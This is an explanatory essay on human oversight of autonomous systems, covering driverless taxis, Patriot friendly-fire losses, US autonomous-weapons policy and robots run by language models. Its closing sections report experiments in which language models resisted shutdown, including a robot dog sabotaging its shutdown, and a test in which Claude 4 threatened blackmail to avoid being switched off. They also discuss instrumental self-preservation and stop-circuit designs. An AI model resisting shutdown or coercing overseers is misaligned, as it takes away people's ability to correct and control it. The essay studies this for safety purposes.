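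Stopping can also be the wrong response. In the same month, a Waymo taxi stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that its two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through a barrier, breaking the barrier and the car's rear window. It isn't clear why the car had stopped there or whether a remote agent was involved. But the car could not escape a much worse collision without some damage, and a rule requiring it to stand still and wait for help would have left it in front of the train.

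### Crash rates without a driver

The main evidence that driverless cars are safe comes from Waymo. Its letter to Markey states that, over their first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the company's figure for San Francisco as 88 per cent. The cars had driven 271.3 million miles by November 2026, according to TechRadar.

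A difference this large is hard to dismiss, particularly since Waymo reports its crashes to the federal road safety regulator and doesn't ask it to keep the descriptions secret. But Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it uses as a benchmark. An average over all human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat.

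The evidence is also weaker for deaths than for serious injuries, because deaths are rare. Waymo puts US road deaths at about 40,000 a year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles in that time, so the rate is about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce between one and two deaths, too few to tell whether a fleet is several times safer or no safer.

Smaller fleets can prove even less. Nuro reports that it has driven 1.7 million miles without an incident that was its fault. When something has not happened in $n$ miles, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at about

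$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Nuro's record works out to about one at-fault incident every 570,000 miles. That record is therefore compatible with a wide range of safety levels, even if outsiders agreed with the company about who was at fault.

Crash rates also leave out some of the harm. If a car blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without crashing, any harm to the patient won't appear in the figures. Good results on ordinary days don't tell us much about an earthquake, when thousands of cars might need help at once while the phone network was failing. Waymo's figures support the claim that its cars crash less than people do in normal traffic, but the December power cut is better evidence of how the fleet would cope with a disaster.

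### Rules for remote assistance

According to Markey's office, the United States had no federal standards for remote assistance in March 2026, and companies were setting their own limits on delays and their own requirements for staff. Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half of its remote agents, need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey announced a bill that would set standards for delays and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and would require companies to report more.

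The industry has a voluntary code of best practice, and Waymo paid for an outside audit against it in 2025. The audit checked, among other things, that Waymo's agents give advice and don't drive. This is useful, but it doesn't establish how many agents a fleet needs in an emergency. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. It also wants companies to disclose where and for how long their cars get stuck, information that Waymo treats as confidential.

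California has gone further on emergency calls with a 2024 law, AB 1777, which from 1 July 2026 requires companies to have a phone line that connects emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds. The need was clear even before the power cut. In June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. However, San Francisco's fire department told KQED that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car even when firefighters get through.

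## Air-defence systems and armed robots

An air-defence battery protects itself from an incoming missile by firing, which cannot be undone, whereas a driverless taxi that is unsure what it has hit can stand still while somebody finds out. In March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado combat aircraft that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the Patriot's.

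### One minute to decide

The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading for them. Their equipment sent a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

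A human was therefore in the loop, and a minute is plenty of time to notice a symbol and press a button. But the crew also had to find out whether the symbol was right, and the board identified several things that made this difficult:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, so they were broad enough for a friendly aircraft to meet them.
- The crew had trained on generic threats, not on the weapons Iraq had or on how to spot a false alarm. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.
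- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters and had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado's equipment for answering the radio query had probably failed.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

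An apparent missile attack on the battery gave the crew the authority to fire without asking headquarters and a strong reason not to wait. But both depended on a single mistaken classification by the software, and the radio query that should have exposed the mistake didn't work. To hold fire, the crew would have had to overrule a system they had learned to trust, with no evidence against it, while believing their own lives were at risk. The crew had to approve the launch, but their approval added almost no protection against the software's mistake.

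On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the Patriot operators believed they were tracking a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself after an order came to bring the launchers from standby to ready. Between the two losses, the pilot of a US F-16, also acting in self-defence, fired a real anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

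In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the radio identification system had worked poorly and that the batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which works for a heavy missile attack, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. There had been about 41,000 friendly flights and 60 Patriot units. Even if the system had mistaken only one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would have done so about twice.

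How much a crew should trust an alarm also depends on how many anti-radiation missiles the enemy is firing. Suppose the software detects every real missile and wrongly flags 4 out of 40,000 friendly flights. If the enemy fires 36 missiles, 90 per cent of the alarms are real. If it fires four, half are real, and if it fires none, every alarm is false. The software is equally accurate in all three cases, so a crew can't tell from its accuracy alone how likely an alarm is to be real. This is why it mattered that the crew who shot down the Tornado had not trained on the threats specific to Iraq.

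The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Both would help if the operators also had information the software lacked, such as a list of friendly aircraft due back at that hour. Without such information, a second approval button would probably have made no difference.

### A robot that can afford to wait

The Patriot crew had to consider that waiting might kill them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007) that an armed robot would not have this reason to shoot, because it needs little or no self-preservation drive. It could therefore hold fire when unsure of its target, and a commander could sacrifice it if necessary.

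Arkin thought this was one of several reasons robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They would not act out of fear or anger, and they might be less likely to interpret new information to fit earlier assumptions. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules. He was describing a research programme and did not claim that existing robots could do this.

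A simple sum shows the force of the argument. Let $p$ be the chance that a target really is attacking, $B$ the loss to the robot's own side if it holds fire against a real attacker, and $A$ the harm if it shoots at something harmless. Shooting does less harm on average only if $pB > (1-p)A$, which means

$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

| What the robot's side could lose by waiting | Certainty needed to shoot |
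|---|---|
| As much as a mistaken shot would destroy | 50% |
| A tenth as much | 91% |
| A hundredth as much | 99% |

If a soldier is 95 per cent sure that someone is about to kill him, and he counts his own life equally with the other person's, the calculation favours shooting. At the same level of certainty, a robot that counts for a hundredth as much as a person should wait. The laws of war don't reduce to this calculation, but it shows why an expendable machine can wait for better evidence.

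However, $B$ includes everything the robot protects. A Patriot battery with nobody inside would still be defending the air base behind it, so its loss would not be a minor harm. Commanders may also value the machine highly for its own sake. A robot ship can cost tens of millions of dollars and carry equipment that an enemy would want to capture. If its commander counts losing the ship as a tenth as bad as a mistaken shot, instead of a hundredth, the certainty required before it fires falls from 99 to 91 per cent. People can therefore give a robot a low threshold for shooting even if it has no self-preservation drive.

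The argument also depends on the robot's estimate of $p$. Holding fire when confidence is low helps only if the estimate is low when it should be. The Patriot's software had no fear for its own survival, yet it classified the Tornado as a missile. A robot that required 99 per cent certainty would also have fired if its software had reported 99.9 per cent. Most of the failures that the British inquiry found, including the broad criteria and the missing communications, would affect a machine without fear as much as a frightened crew.

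A robot that has no drive to protect itself will not necessarily show restraint either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that since the early 1990s has been able to find and attack radars without an operator's help. The Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, but its designers used this expendability to hit targets rather than to let the drone wait for better evidence.

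Governments may also be readier to use force if losing a robot matters little to them. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, told the news site NOTUS that once AI takes humans out of decisions to kill, "it becomes easier to kill people", and so easier to go to war (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). His objection is about the number of missions, while Arkin's argument is about conduct within each one, so both could be right. If careful robots halve the mistaken deaths per mission but a government sends out three times as many missions, mistaken deaths rise by 50 per cent.

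The Pentagon wants weapons cheap enough to lose. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic systems across the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes this as part of a shift from costly weapons to cheaper autonomous ones, and notes that drones in Ukraine have reduced the risk to pilots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a mission statement that includes "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying things worth more than the weapons used. The command should be partly operational by October 2027. A government that risks few of its own people has one less reason to avoid fighting, though none of this shows that the United States will fight more often.

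### The directive and its exemptions

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers three categories:

- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it.
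- An operator-supervised autonomous system also works this way, but an operator can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Just Security roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with a human in the loop and the supervised category with a human on the loop. All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

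The 2012 directive made an exception for supervised weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided the weapons did not select humans as targets. The exception follows from the time-budget test. If 20 rockets arrive within 30 seconds and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only six. More operators could approve more shots, but a faster attack would overwhelm them too, as a power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote agents.

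The 2023 directive kept this exception and added one for robots. Supervised weapons no longer need the senior review if they defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" against materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A drone or robot boat may therefore carry a weapon that selects and fires on such targets to defend the vehicle, while a human supervises.

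| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defence of people in bases and vehicles | No senior review if the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | The same, and the weapon can be somewhere else on a network |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | No senior review |
| Must the attack on an uncrewed vehicle be time-critical? | No exemption | No |
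| Loss of communications | Uncrewed platforms with semi-autonomous weapons must not pick new targets | No separate rule |

The new exemption is broader than the old one in one respect, because it requires an attack to be time-critical only when the weapon is defending people. If a robot boat detects another boat 1.5 km away, approaching at 15 m/s, it has 100 seconds before they meet. With a working satellite link, an operator could look at the picture, call the other boat on the radio and approve or forbid a shot. The exemption would still cover a weapon that made the choice itself. If a small drone appears 500 m away, approaching at 50 m/s, the boat has only 10 seconds, and the case for automatic defence is much stronger.

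The restriction to "materiel" rules out a weapon that picks out individual people, but it does not guarantee that nobody is inside what the weapon hits. An aircraft is materiel even when it has a pilot, as the Tornado and the F/A-18 did.

The exemption is reasonable because an uncrewed vehicle may be far from friendly forces, and if it can't defend itself, an enemy may be able to disable or capture it at little risk. Systems that skip the senior review still need testing and a legal review, and officials have to document why the exemption applies. But the exemption makes it easier to approve a weapon that protects a robot by force, whereas Arkin argued that a robot could hold fire because it had no life to protect.

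A threatened robot can often withdraw, as the drone with radar did, or jam whatever is approaching instead of shooting at it. The directive separately exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and the 2012 text gives electronic attack as an example. Jamming lowers $A$ in the sum above. If losing the robot is a hundredth as bad as a mistaken shot, and jamming something harmless is only as bad as losing the robot, the robot needs 50 per cent certainty to jam but 99 per cent to shoot. Designers could therefore let a robot jam early and require human approval for lethal force.

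### When an armed robot loses its link

An unarmed robot that loses contact can stop, turn back or return to base. Under the 2012 directive, if an uncrewed platform's communications failed or deteriorated, its semi-autonomous weapons were not allowed to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. They could still finish an attack in progress.

The 2023 directive has no such sentence. Its definitions still contain part of the rule, since a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A drone that started choosing its own targets when an enemy jammed it would have an autonomous mode, so it would need the senior review unless an exemption applied. Systems must also stop an engagement, or get further input from the operator, if they can't complete it within the intended time and area.

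The gap is clearer for a supervised weapon that defends a robot boat, because nobody can intervene without a link. It would be sensible to make such a weapon hold fire when it loses contact, but the directive does not explicitly require this. Under such a rule, an enemy could stop the boat's guns from firing by jamming its radio, which is presumably why a navy might resist it.

Even the selection of a target can become uncertain while a weapon is in flight. Just Security describes a brigade sending a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one, because the operator chose a formation and the directive does not count "any tank of this model" as a specific target group. The operator could choose again if the link still works, but designers have to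 decide beforehand how long the original choice remains valid without one.

### An order to update the rules

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

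The deadline was 3 September 2026. The Pentagon did not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. Officials could have revised it privately, because the memorandum does not require them to publish the result.

The White House memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that are reliable and controllable, with commanders remaining accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop would meet that definition, which does not require anyone to approve an attack in advance.

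A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire. He worried that the Pentagon would cut back testing or human judgment to save time. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allies so that the host country would expel American forces, a danger the Patriot inquiries did not have to consider. He wanted answers by 26 June but had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

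Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that the existing text could accommodate new technology. But he thought Congress should legislate the human's role in decisions to use force. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't define that phrase any more clearly than the directive. It would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons.

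The Pentagon is already speeding up approvals for a related group of weapons, those that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes instructions of 28 September 2026 that lawyers should complete a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Delay is a risk because troops waiting for a weapon may have no defence against drones. But the Patriot crew in Kuwait also had to weigh delay against the risk of firing, and the missing communications equipment shows the danger of putting a weapon into service before everything it depends on has arrived. The instructions don't change the rules on when troops may fire.

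### Doctrine that foresees human monitoring

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose their targets. It did not release the document, but Bloomberg News gained access to it and described it in a report that NDTV republished. A new chapter contrasts the current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This change would move people from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

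The doctrine also cautions against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It describes a possible future, while Directive 3000.09 still governs which weapons the military may develop and field.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. An official told NOTUS that the directive itself maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. The claim may accurately describe what the military does now. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons. It also notes that the maker of the Altius drone marketed it with an operator on the loop but said in 2023 that the operator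 still had to approve each attack. However, the claim is wrong about the directive, which does not contain the phrase "in the loop" and defines a supervised weapon as one that can choose and engage targets with no further input.

Even where the claim is true, it can guarantee little, since a person approved the launch against the Tornado. To judge whether such approval is a meaningful check, outsiders would need to know how long operators have to decide, what information they see besides the software's assessment, and how often they refuse.

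Human Rights Watch made a similar complaint about the directive in 2023, when it criticised the failure to define "appropriate levels" of judgment or name who decides what is appropriate. American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. This is reasonable, since shooting down a rocket and attacking a convoy call for different amounts of deliberation. But someone has to check how officials apply a standard that varies with the situation, and the reviews take place in private. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. The department later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

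Human Rights Watch also objects that senior officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and that the 2023 text uses the word "control" less than its predecessor. A Pentagon official explained that people had been unsure how control differed from judgment. The two differed in Kuwait, where the crew controlled the launch but had too little information to judge it well. Supporters saw the rewrite as a practical improvement, and Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart and a working group to help developers through the process but imposed no major new limits.

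### Talks at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The UN's leadership wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reported in July 2026 that countries had made modest progress and had discussed draft text as recently as 2025, but had not met the main goals, partly because they could not agree on a definition.

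By 2023, more than 70 countries supported a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. The organisation wants states to ban weapons that target people and any that operate without "meaningful human control", and to regulate the rest. The United States opposed negotiating a treaty at that time and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

Such a ban might not cover the Patriot, because its targets were supposed to be missiles and its operators had some control over both launches. Negotiators would have to decide whether operators have meaningful control when they have one minute to act on a symbol on a screen and a failed radio query.

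## Robots run by language models and the off switch

Unlike a Patriot battery, a robot run by a language model might have a reason to keep people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a drive to protect itself. Language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, and roboticists now use them as planners. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how this works in Google DeepMind's robots. A reasoning model takes an instruction in ordinary words, works out the steps and tracks progress, and a second model turns each step into movements. The planner works towards a goal, and a shutdown can stop it from reaching that goal.

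### Fetching the coffee

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a useful subgoal for machines with almost any objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his argument that even a robot indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would keep it from its objective. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, puts it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

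Suppose a robot's score depends only on whether it delivers the coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the off switch would raise its chance of success by up to 10 percentage points, with no penalty to its score. Researchers call this self-preservation instrumental because it is only a means to another goal. It should disappear once the coffee is delivered, unlike the self-preservation drives that some engineers deliberately built into experimental robots.

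However, a means can turn into an end during training. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people often choose things for what they lead to, and that common methods of learning goals from people's choices can't distinguish these from things chosen for their own sake. In a robot version of their example, the robot waits about 100 steps for a job, loses 1 point by spending one step at its charger, and then completes the job for 20 points. It earns 19 points about every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

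Now suppose the robot has wrongly learned that a step at the charger is worth 1 point. Under this mistaken reward, working earns 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while sitting at the charger earns 1 per step. The robot therefore stays at the charger for good, and its owner loses a point at every step. Marklund and colleagues don't discuss shutdown, but a robot could perhaps learn to value staying switched on in the same way, if its trainers consistently preferred robots that kept running.

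### Many goals at once

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the coffee argument proves less than people suppose. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that staying on helps with a wide range of single goals. But an agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for what people want, can conflict with self-preservation. Whether the agent avoids shutdown then depends on which goals it has and how much weight it gives each.

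If a robot gains 10 points for delivering the coffee and loses 15 for defying a shutdown order, resisting leaves it 5 points worse off than complying. If it loses only 8 points for defiance, resisting leaves it 2 points better off. The coffee argument doesn't establish whether a robot's penalty for defiance is larger or smaller than its reward for the task.

Defenders of the argument have tried to make it more rigorous. Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, proved that under six assumptions an agent that expects to do better with its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things it finds but drops them when he tells it to. An agent that cares about people's wishes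 would likewise distinguish between carrying on when nobody objects and carrying on after an order to stop. The order also gives it information, because people who ask a machine to stop often know of a danger that it has missed.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training determines how an agent behaves in situations it has met but leaves its behaviour in other situations open, so that all the goals that fit its training are equally likely. They construct a new situation in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible for current models, which generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.

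Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe because nobody could shut it down, and his demand for more evidence of that is fair. A robot's owner has a more modest worry, since a heavy machine that ignores its off switch one time in a hundred is dangerous even if it poses no threat to humanity. To prevent this, the robot's maker has to weight obedience and self-preservation correctly in every situation the robot might meet. The makers of Asimov's fictional robot Speedy meant its rule of obedience to outweigh self-preservation, but in one situation it didn't.

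### A robot dog and unclear instructions

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a patrolling robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. When instructed to allow shutdown, it resisted less often, though it still sometimes did so in simulation. With only ten trials, the physical result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

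One explanation is that the model had a motive to continue, either to finish its patrol or to stay switched on. Another is that its instructions were unclear, and it may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its job instead of an order that took priority.

Most of the evidence on this question comes from an earlier Palisade experiment with software alone, which Thorstad reviews. Thirteen models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still answered later questions in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

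Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer by telling three models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot repeated part of this with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs with Palisade's instructions, which already asked it to allow shutdown, and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind's. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate with DeepMind's instructions could still be as high as 3 per cent. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

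It is tempting to conclude that the instructions were the whole problem. But a clear order could also work by outweighing a motive to finish the task, so both explanations predict that resistance will fall. Other changes to the test would separate them better:

| Change to the test | If the model wants to finish the task | If it wants to keep running | If the instructions were unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
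| The shutdown comes after the task is done | Resistance ends | Resistance continues | Resistance ends |
| Another robot will finish the task | Resistance falls | No change | No change |
| Shutdown clearly has priority, but the task is far more important | Resistance may return | No change | No resistance |
| Shutdown clearly has priority, but it is permanent | No change | Resistance may return | No resistance |

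DeepMind's team tried something close to the last of these. They told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and that a more capable system would replace them, and the models still complied. This is evidence against a wish to survive, at least in those three models. Thorstad recounts a different test that points the other way, in which Anthropic's Claude 4, given fictional emails about its coming shutdown, threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Unclear instructions seem a less natural explanation for blackmail than for continuing to work on math problems.

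Even if unclear instructions fully explain what the robot dog did, this is only partly reassuring. Its owner can rewrite the instructions once the problem is known, which is much easier than removing a motive. But a visitor who presses a red button on a robot hasn't read its instructions and can't know whether they are clear enough.

### When a robot should defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

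Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is then worth

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$$

on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never errs, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The human's decision tells the robot something it didn't know, and the robot gains 6 points from it.

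Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot doesn't need a special rule about off switches as long as its goal is to satisfy the human's preferences and it is uncertain what they are.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

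$$0.7(1-e) \times 10 - 0.3e \times 20 = 7 - 13e$$

This is better than acting at once as long as $e$ is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the robot does slightly worse with a human who decides by coin toss than with no human at all.

The single error rate is a simplification, because people in the original model err more often when less is at stake. With a typical setting of that model, a human might wrongly stop the good action 27 per cent of the time but allow the bad one only 12 per cent, and deferring would be worth about 4.4. *The Off-Switch Game* also gives the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

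A robot's confidence affects whether it defers as much as the human's skill does. If the robot assigns the action a 2 per cent chance of being bad, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2$e$, so it will defer only to a human who errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. If it is certain the action is good, it will defer only to a human who never errs. This is reasonable when the robot's confidence is justified, but a wrongly confident robot will bypass its supervisor when it needs correcting. Designers can't solve this by making the robot uncertain about everything, because a robot with too little confidence is of little use.

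The original game has no cost of delay, which matters a great deal for a machine in motion. Adding a cost $c$ for the wait, whatever the human decides, makes deferring worthwhile only if

$$7 - 13e - c > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad c < 6 - 13e$$

| Chance that the human errs | Value of deferring before the cost of delay | Highest cost of delay worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
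| 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

If the robot loses half a point for each second it waits and the human is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the robot should wait up to 9.4 seconds. The loss per second depends on what the robot is doing. A parked Mars rover loses almost nothing by waiting 25 minutes for an answer, whereas a robot about to hit someone may lose all 6 points in half a second.

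Letting the robot do this calculation is also dangerous. A robot that overestimates the harm from delay or the human's error rate will conclude that it shouldn't wait, using the same reasoning that makes a well-informed robot defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only from the off switch. If it could find out some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, which nobody can take for granted in a language model.

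### A stop the model can't reach

A robot's owner can fit a stop button that works regardless of how the language model behaves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends combining its models with separate, hardware-specific low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. A stop circuit can use the same separation, with the button connected to a safety controller between the planning model and the motors. The model can send movement requests to this controller but can't reprogram, mute or restart it. If the button only sends a message to software that the model can change, the model may be able to prevent the stop. A remote stop, like the pendant for Agility's humanoids, should go through the same controller, which also has to lower a walking robot before cutting the power.

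Written rules are a weaker protection, because they work only if the model follows them. *LEASH* (2026) tests a safety layer that gives a safety policy to language models planning for robots. In simulation, the layer cut the rate of harm from 11.2 per cent to zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the model's success rate rose slightly. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon seemed not to follow the policy in some runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 38 per cent of runs on a physical robot, partly because of unstable movements. Four other models caused no harm on the physical robot, but each had only 13 runs, so their true rates of harm could be over 20 per cent.

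A separate circuit has limits too. It stops the robot's body, but the model may be running in a data centre and directing several other robots, which keep moving. Somebody also has to press the button, and people may not do so even when the machine doesn't resist being stopped and the danger is in plain view. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past him for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later.

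### A duty to keep systems stoppable

Perez, a law professor, argues that lawmakers think too much about the stop button and too little about who may press it, on what evidence and what happens next. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops them in a safe state. A South Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown of intelligent information services, and in July 2026 a member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again.

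The EU wording doesn't define a safe state, which is the hardest question to settle for robots. Standing still is safe for a robot arm bolted to the floor but not for a car on railway tracks. A law could hardly list the safe state for every machine, but it could require the maker to specify one for each situation and show that the machine reaches it.

Perez also had two language models classify some 1,200 incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped it, they mostly lacked the technical means in cases of physical harm, and the legal authority in cases of economic and informational harm. This suggests that requiring robots to have a working stop would do more good than creating new legal powers to order a stop. Perez proposes both, with a duty to maintain the means of stopping at every point where someone could halt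 the system, and safeguards for when the stop fails. Covering every point matters for robots run by models in a data centre, because the company that owns the robot, the company that runs the model and the person next to the machine may each control a different switch.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) reverses the coffee argument by suggesting that an AI's primary goal should be to be shut down, with useful work only as a second-best goal. Its developers would put it in a weak inner enclosure, with a shutdown button that is easy to reach just outside, and surround both with an outer enclosure as strong as they can make it. An AI of ordinary ability couldn't get to the button, so it would do its work, but one that became dangerously capable would get out of the inner enclosure and shut itself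 down.

The developers would have to make sure that each dangerous ability gave the AI a way out. If they were worried about an AI gaining unrestricted internet access, they could set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If they feared that it could manipulate people, they could offer puzzles about what people think and feel that were easier than real manipulation, and open the enclosure when the AI solved them.

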